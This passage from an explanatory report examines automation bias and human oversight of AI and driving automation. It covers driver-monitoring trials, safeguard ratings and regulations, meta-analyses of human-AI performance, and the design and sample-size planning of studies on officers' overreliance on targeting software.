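Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion worked no better than waiting for it or asking for it. All three designs let people form their own view first, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from less anchoring and how much from more thought in general. One of the groups that saw the suggestion immediately also saw the AI's confidence level whenever the AI was unsure, but did no better than the people who saw only the explanation.

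Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Staff may therefore ask for the version that protects them least. They also report that the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy difficult thinking. That was true for choosing the best replacement, but the gains in identifying the ingredient to remove were similar, at 21 percentage points for people who enjoy such thinking and 17 for the others.

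A targeting headquarters could use any of these designs. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets would take more than eight hours of one officer's time, which is acceptable if the officer spends the wait looking at the pictures. A driver cannot use them, because the car acts continuously and does not pause for the driver to check each decision.

### Watching the driver

Carmakers monitor drivers and alert them when their attention wanders. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter monitoring system than the one in the BlueCruise crashes. In a simulator in Munich, 45 people drove the same city commute five times over about a week and a half. The car had hands-free partial automation, and a tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach.

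The car alerted drivers who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds or exceeded Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances away. The alerts became more frequent if drivers did not look back at the road.

Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to slow down for a speed-limit sign and a construction barrier, and gave no warning. A driver passing the sign at 30 km/h had 5.8 seconds, or about 48 m, before hitting the barrier. Stopping from that speed takes about 17 m with the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier examples.

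The car had worked perfectly until then for 22 of the drivers. Nineteen of them had not intervened by the time they passed the sign. Eight let the time to collision fall below 1.5 seconds, apparently including the two who hit the barrier (9% of the 22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 29%).

All the drivers had the monitoring, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have crashed without it. But it shows that drivers can respond dangerously late even when a system tracks their eyes and counts repeated glances. The Volvo experiments suggested the same.

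The drivers in Munich may also have adapted to the alerts. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time on every drive, but individual glances seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this change statistically. Glances became shorter again on the last drive, perhaps because people expected something to happen on the final day. The volunteers who borrowed a Tesla for a month adapted more clearly, since they set off more first alerts over time but let fewer escalate.

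The other 23 drivers in Munich had a car that asked them to take over five times on each drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that meeting these limits kept trust in check and improved drivers' interventions. Trust averaged 3.21 out of 5 in this group, compared with 3.54 in the other. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. They tested one group in spring 2024 and the other that autumn, and the autumn group already trusted the car less before its first drive. Some of the later differences in behaviour may also have come from who was in each group.

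If the conclusion is right, it agrees with the training trial, in which seeing failures worked better than hearing about them. A carmaker would not want to add failures on purpose, but it could reveal those that already occur, for instance by telling the driver each time the car nearly lost track of the lane.

Most systems on sale have had weaker safeguards than the one in Munich. IIHS tested 14 systems in March 2024 and rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The acceptable system was Teammate, on the Lexus LS. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists GM's Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as the marginal systems, and Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot among the poor ones.

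For a good rating, IIHS requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give escalating visual and audible alerts when attention strays, and make the driver take part in automatic lane changes. These requirements are sensible, but the ratings assess a car's safeguards, not its crash record, so they do not show that drivers of the Lexus crash less. The evidence for monitoring hands is particularly weak. Holding the wheel made no measurable difference on Volvo's test track, though a system that checked hands might notice a driver holding a phone where the gaze camera could not detect it.

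### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171 covers the approval of new driver-assistance systems in many countries, but not in the United States. Nkusi and colleagues explain that the regulation requires cars to track the driver's gaze, with head position as a fallback, and allows hands-free driving while the driver is watching the road. Systems approved under an earlier regulation typically checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel.

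Requiring cars to track drivers' eyes is reasonable, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. But no trial described here has shown that eye tracking prevents crashes, and the rule seems to let drivers reset the alert timer too easily. In the version that Nkusi and colleagues built to match the regulation, the car gives an alert after the driver looks away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. BlueCruise used the same two figures in the San Antonio crash, where brief glances kept the alerts from sounding. That crash shows that the short reset can fail, but a single case can't show how often it does. Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances might help, but carmakers can choose to ignore its rating scheme.

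Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. There is little evidence that such awareness reduces over-reliance. Skitka's students knew that their program could be wrong, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In the process-control trial, people who had only heard about possible failures missed more failures than people who had seen some. Overseers need the power to override a system, but they can use it to correct an error only if they notice the error.

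The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not cover the targeting officer's software. The article would not directly cover the driver's car either, because the Act leaves vehicles largely to their own approval rules.

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. It says that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

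Training is worth trying, but the evidence for this use is weak. In the process-control trial, experience of failures helped people notice problems that the aid had missed. It made no measurable difference to whether they followed a wrong recommendation, which is the mistake made by the officer who approves the house. Showing the age of the newest picture beside the recommendation has somewhat better experimental support than a lecture on automation bias, although that support comes from people solving mazes for small sums of money.

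## What each research design can demonstrate

The maze experiments showed that people accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation is easy to check. They can't show how many wrong targets an officer approves in a year. People often use evidence for one claim about overtrust to support another, because a sentence like "officers trust the software too much" can mean several things:

- People rely on the system's output when it is wrong.
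- They rely on it more than is optimal, given what they could know and what checking costs.
- Their trust in the system causes this reliance.
- Joint performance suffers, so the person and the system together do worse than the better of the two alone.
- This happens at a known rate in real use.

Following a system's wrong output, relying on the system too much, and trusting it too much each need their own evidence. Students in Skitka's experiment followed about two-thirds of their program's wrong instructions, yet they gave more right answers overall than students who had no program. A ship's officer who checks the navigation at the best possible interval will still rely on a wrong position now and then. A military officer who has 30 seconds to review each target may approve far too many without trusting the software at all.

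### Which design supports which claim

In the table, "yes" means that a well-run study of this kind can support the claim, though many published ones do not.

| Design | Reliance on wrong output | More reliance than is optimal | Trust is the cause | Joint performance suffers | Known rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Yes: the experimenter plants the errors | Partly: someone must also work out the best policy | Partly: few experimenters vary trust at random | Yes: it can score person, machine and both together | No: the experimenter sets the failure rate |
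| Simulator or test track | Yes: every driver meets the same staged failure | Partly: the driver's duty is clear, but the ideal amount of looking is not | Partly: different introductions can raise or lower trust | Partly: few studies include manual drivers | No: volunteers expect something to happen |
| Targeting experiment | Partly: some only ask for approval and have no right answer | Partly: participants rarely know the adviser's record | Partly: describing the adviser may change more than trust | Rarely: advice made right or wrong at random has no real accuracy | No: nobody faces real consequences |
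| Observation on public roads | Partly: cameras film inattention but very few failures | No: nobody knows how much looking each road needed | No: drivers choose when to switch the system on | Partly: insurers can compare cars but not how drivers used them | Partly: film gives rates of distraction, not of crashes |
| Accident investigation | Yes: recorders can show it for a single crash | Partly: a long, clear view of the hazard makes it likely | No: a recorder cannot show what a driver expected | No: there is no matching drive without the system | No: successful interventions leave no record |
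| Wartime report | Partly: an inquiry must first establish the truth | No: orders and time limits are often secret | No: evidence of motives comes from a few witnesses | No: nobody knows what unaided officers would have decided | No: armies rarely publish the number of decisions |
| Trial of a remedy | Yes: it counts wrong advice accepted with and without the remedy | Partly: it must also count good advice rejected | Partly: a remedy may change effort as well as trust | Yes: it can compare the result with the machine alone | No: participants know they are in a trial |

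No design has a clear "yes" in the last column, but researchers can sometimes estimate a real-world rate by combining two designs. Suppose fleet records show that a car fails to react to a stopped vehicle five times per million km. If 28% of drivers then hit the vehicle, as on Volvo's test track, there would be 1.4 such crashes per million km. The weak point is the 28%, because drivers who almost never see a failure may be less ready for one than volunteers on a test track.

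### What pooled studies add

Pooling many experiments reduces the effect of chance, and has been most useful for studying how well people and AI perform together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

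People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

The breakdown of the −0.23 suggests something closer to underreliance than overreliance. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The accuracy of such a pair is the AI's accuracy, plus the wrong advice the person corrects, minus the right advice the person replaces with a wrong answer. The pair can therefore do worse than the AI only if the person introduces more errors than they correct. Where the AI was better, people would on average have done better by following it.

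Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. The "best possible" column is a calculation that assumes the person's errors were independent of the AI's.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
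|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The people classifying birds came within 5 points of the best possible score, while those judging reviews fell 19 points short. This fits the suggestion, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

The average effect is a poor guide to any one setting. About 98% of the variation between results was not due to sampling error, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of it. They included only experiments that reported separate scores for the person, the AI and the two together. The comparison required these scores, but the rule excludes most research on supervising a machine, and their date range excludes the classic gauge and autopilot experiments. The pooled result therefore applies more to a targeting officer advised by AI than to a driver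 supervising automation. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results in which AI helped people, so the estimate of 0.64 for that benefit is probably too high. They found no such signs for the estimate of −0.23, which compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total, but about 9,000 of them come from one study, Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey. The review describes the results without calculating an average effect, so it can suggest what increases or reduces automation bias but not how large the bias is.

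The experiments in Romeo and Conti's review measure automation bias in at least three ways: agreement with wrong advice, changing an answer to match the AI, and the weight of advice. As earlier examples showed, the first two can count people as biased even when the AI did not mislead them. The review also treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing "for simplicity", which makes it harder to tell which one a remedy worked on.

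The reviewers' search required terms such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance", so it could miss experiments that described the same behaviour in other words. They acknowledge that it missed several relevant studies, and they added others from reference lists and their own files. Three of the included studies, on public employment decisions, police work and mental-health triage, found little sign of automation bias, and their participants mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed.

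A review can also repeat a weakness in its sources. Romeo and Conti report that people with the most knowledge of AI relied on it appropriately. They cite the aircraft survey, but its switching rates can't show whether that reliance was appropriate.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) asked why some studies of AI explanations find automation bias and others do not, in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Most of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their normal work. Of the seven studies that gave experts a task like those in their jobs, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

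Ziadeh and Knoche's survey is a useful warning against applying results from online workers to professionals, but its count is rough. They report that nine studies found bias, but their subgroups add up to ten. They give no effect sizes, so a small study that missed a real effect counts the same as a large study that ruled one out. Expertise, motivation and the type of task also varied together, so the survey can't show which of them mattered.

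In at least one experiment, wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced experts' accuracy on a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in joint human-AI performance between experts and other participants.

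### A stronger targeting study

A better study could measure several of these things in the same people. Suppose an army lets researchers test officers who already approve targets with the help of software. The officers judge old cases without knowing the outcome. Later evidence established who was in the building in each case, so the researchers can separate errors from reasonable disagreement. But cases that someone could later verify may be easier than those nobody could, so the officers may make fewer errors than they would in war.

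To measure the harm done by wrong advice, a study needs a group that works without advice, which shows how hard the cases are. Dratsch's experiment compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The harm alone, measured against unaided people, can be much smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology software, cites pooled medical evidence that wrong advice makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If doctors working alone get 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise their error rate to about 25%.

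The officers without advice should also get a second look at each case. In the aircraft task, participants who got no advice in a round could not revise their answers, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure how often people change their answers without advice. If officers without advice abandon a right answer 6% of the time, and officers with wrong advice do so 20% of the time, the advice accounts for only 14 of those 20 percentage points.

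Another group of officers gets the same recommendations, in the same words, from a human analyst instead of the software. If they accept the analyst's mistakes as readily as the other officers accept the software's, the cause is probably deference to advice in general, which a warning about AI would not address.

Researchers need to show officers both correct and incorrect advice to tell whether the officers are judging it better or just becoming more suspicious of all advice. Making the advice wrong at random, as in the aircraft task, spreads errors evenly across easy and hard cases. Real software probably makes more errors on hard cases. Researchers could use mistakes the software has actually made and randomly assign officers to see either the mistake or a corrected recommendation for the same case. This would separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case.

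If officers record an answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can rule out cases where the officers would have agreed with it anyway. But answering first may itself reduce overreliance. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to go along with its mistakes. Researchers can measure the effect of answering first by having only half of the officers do so and comparing how often each half approves wrong targets.

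An experiment on officers' overtrust should use the same failure rate as the real software, so that frequent errors don't put the officers on their guard. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. That error rate might have made them unusually wary if they noticed it. Using serving officers rules out a lack of skill or interest as the explanation for any overtrust. Comparing them with students would repeat the problem in the cadet study, where the groups differed in more than their training.

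The study should also last for months, with the same kinds of error appearing in random order throughout. If officers catch fewer errors in the sixth month than in the first, harder cases are then unlikely to be the reason. A comparison group of officers working without the software would show whether the decline came from using the software or from boredom with the study.

Testing two other claims would require additions to the design. To test whether trust affects how many files officers open, the researchers could randomly choose half the officers and tell them the software's true error rate. If their trust falls and they then open more files, trust is a plausible cause, although knowing the error rate might also make them more careful for other reasons. To test whether officers rely on the software more than is optimal, the army would have to decide beforehand how serious wrong approvals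 are relative to wrong rejections, so that nobody could choose the weighting to suit the results.

A driving study could use much of the same plan. Researchers would lend people the same model of car for six months, randomly choosing which cars had partial automation. Owners normally choose both the system and the roads they use it on, but those choices would not bias the results as long as the researchers compared all of each group's driving. At the end, every driver would meet the same staged hazard on a closed track, though this would be less realistic than the rest of the study. The equivalent of human advice would be a person driving while the participant supervised with a second brake pedal, like a driving instructor.

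### How many people it takes

Suppose officers accept 20% of wrong recommendations, and the researchers want to know whether a new display reduces this to 10%. Each officer sees one wrong recommendation. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, with a 5% two-sided test. An approximate formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

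where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Here it gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196.

A slightly more exact calculation gives 199 officers per group, so the study needs about 400 in total. The West Point experiment had 236 cadets in total. With 50 officers per group, the study would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the improvement, so several small studies that found no significant effect may all have missed the same useful remedy. Rarer errors require larger studies. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 people per group.

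Showing each person several failures reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally. A careless officer tends to be careless every time, so a second failure adds less information than a second officer. If each person sees *m* failures and the correlation between one person's responses is *ρ*, the number of people needed is multiplied by [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]/*m*. The table applies this to the figure of 199.

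| Failures per person | People per group if *ρ* = 0.1 | If *ρ* = 0.3 | If *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| 5 | 56 | 88 | 136 |
| 20 | 29 | 67 | 124 |

If the correlation between one person's responses to different failures is 0.3, testing each person on five failures instead of one cuts the number of participants needed by more than half, but adding another 15 failures reduces it by only 21 more people per group.

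How realistic a study can be depends on how often the real system fails. If a tenth of the software's recommendations are wrong, as the Israeli army's reported check of Lavender suggested, an officer will see about five errors in 50 recommendations. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the officer would have to review about 5,000 recommendations to see five errors, which would take about 83 hours at one a minute. The researchers would then have to run a very long study or make the software fail more often than it really does.

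Repeated system failures are a bigger problem in driving studies than in military targeting experiments, because each failure warns the driver to expect another. An officer who approves a wrong target in an experiment need not be told, so the next error can still be a surprise. Researchers can analyse each driver's first failure separately, but then they need the full 199 drivers.

A study in which nobody makes the error also leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent people all avoid the error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, which is about 3/*n* because −ln 0.05 is about 3. None of the 30 drivers with low or middling trust on Volvo's test track hit the object, but up to about 10% of such drivers might do so. Because *n* is the number of people, it stays at 30 even if each driver sees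 20 hazards. To show that fewer than one driver in 1,000 would miss a hazard, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers and find that none missed it.
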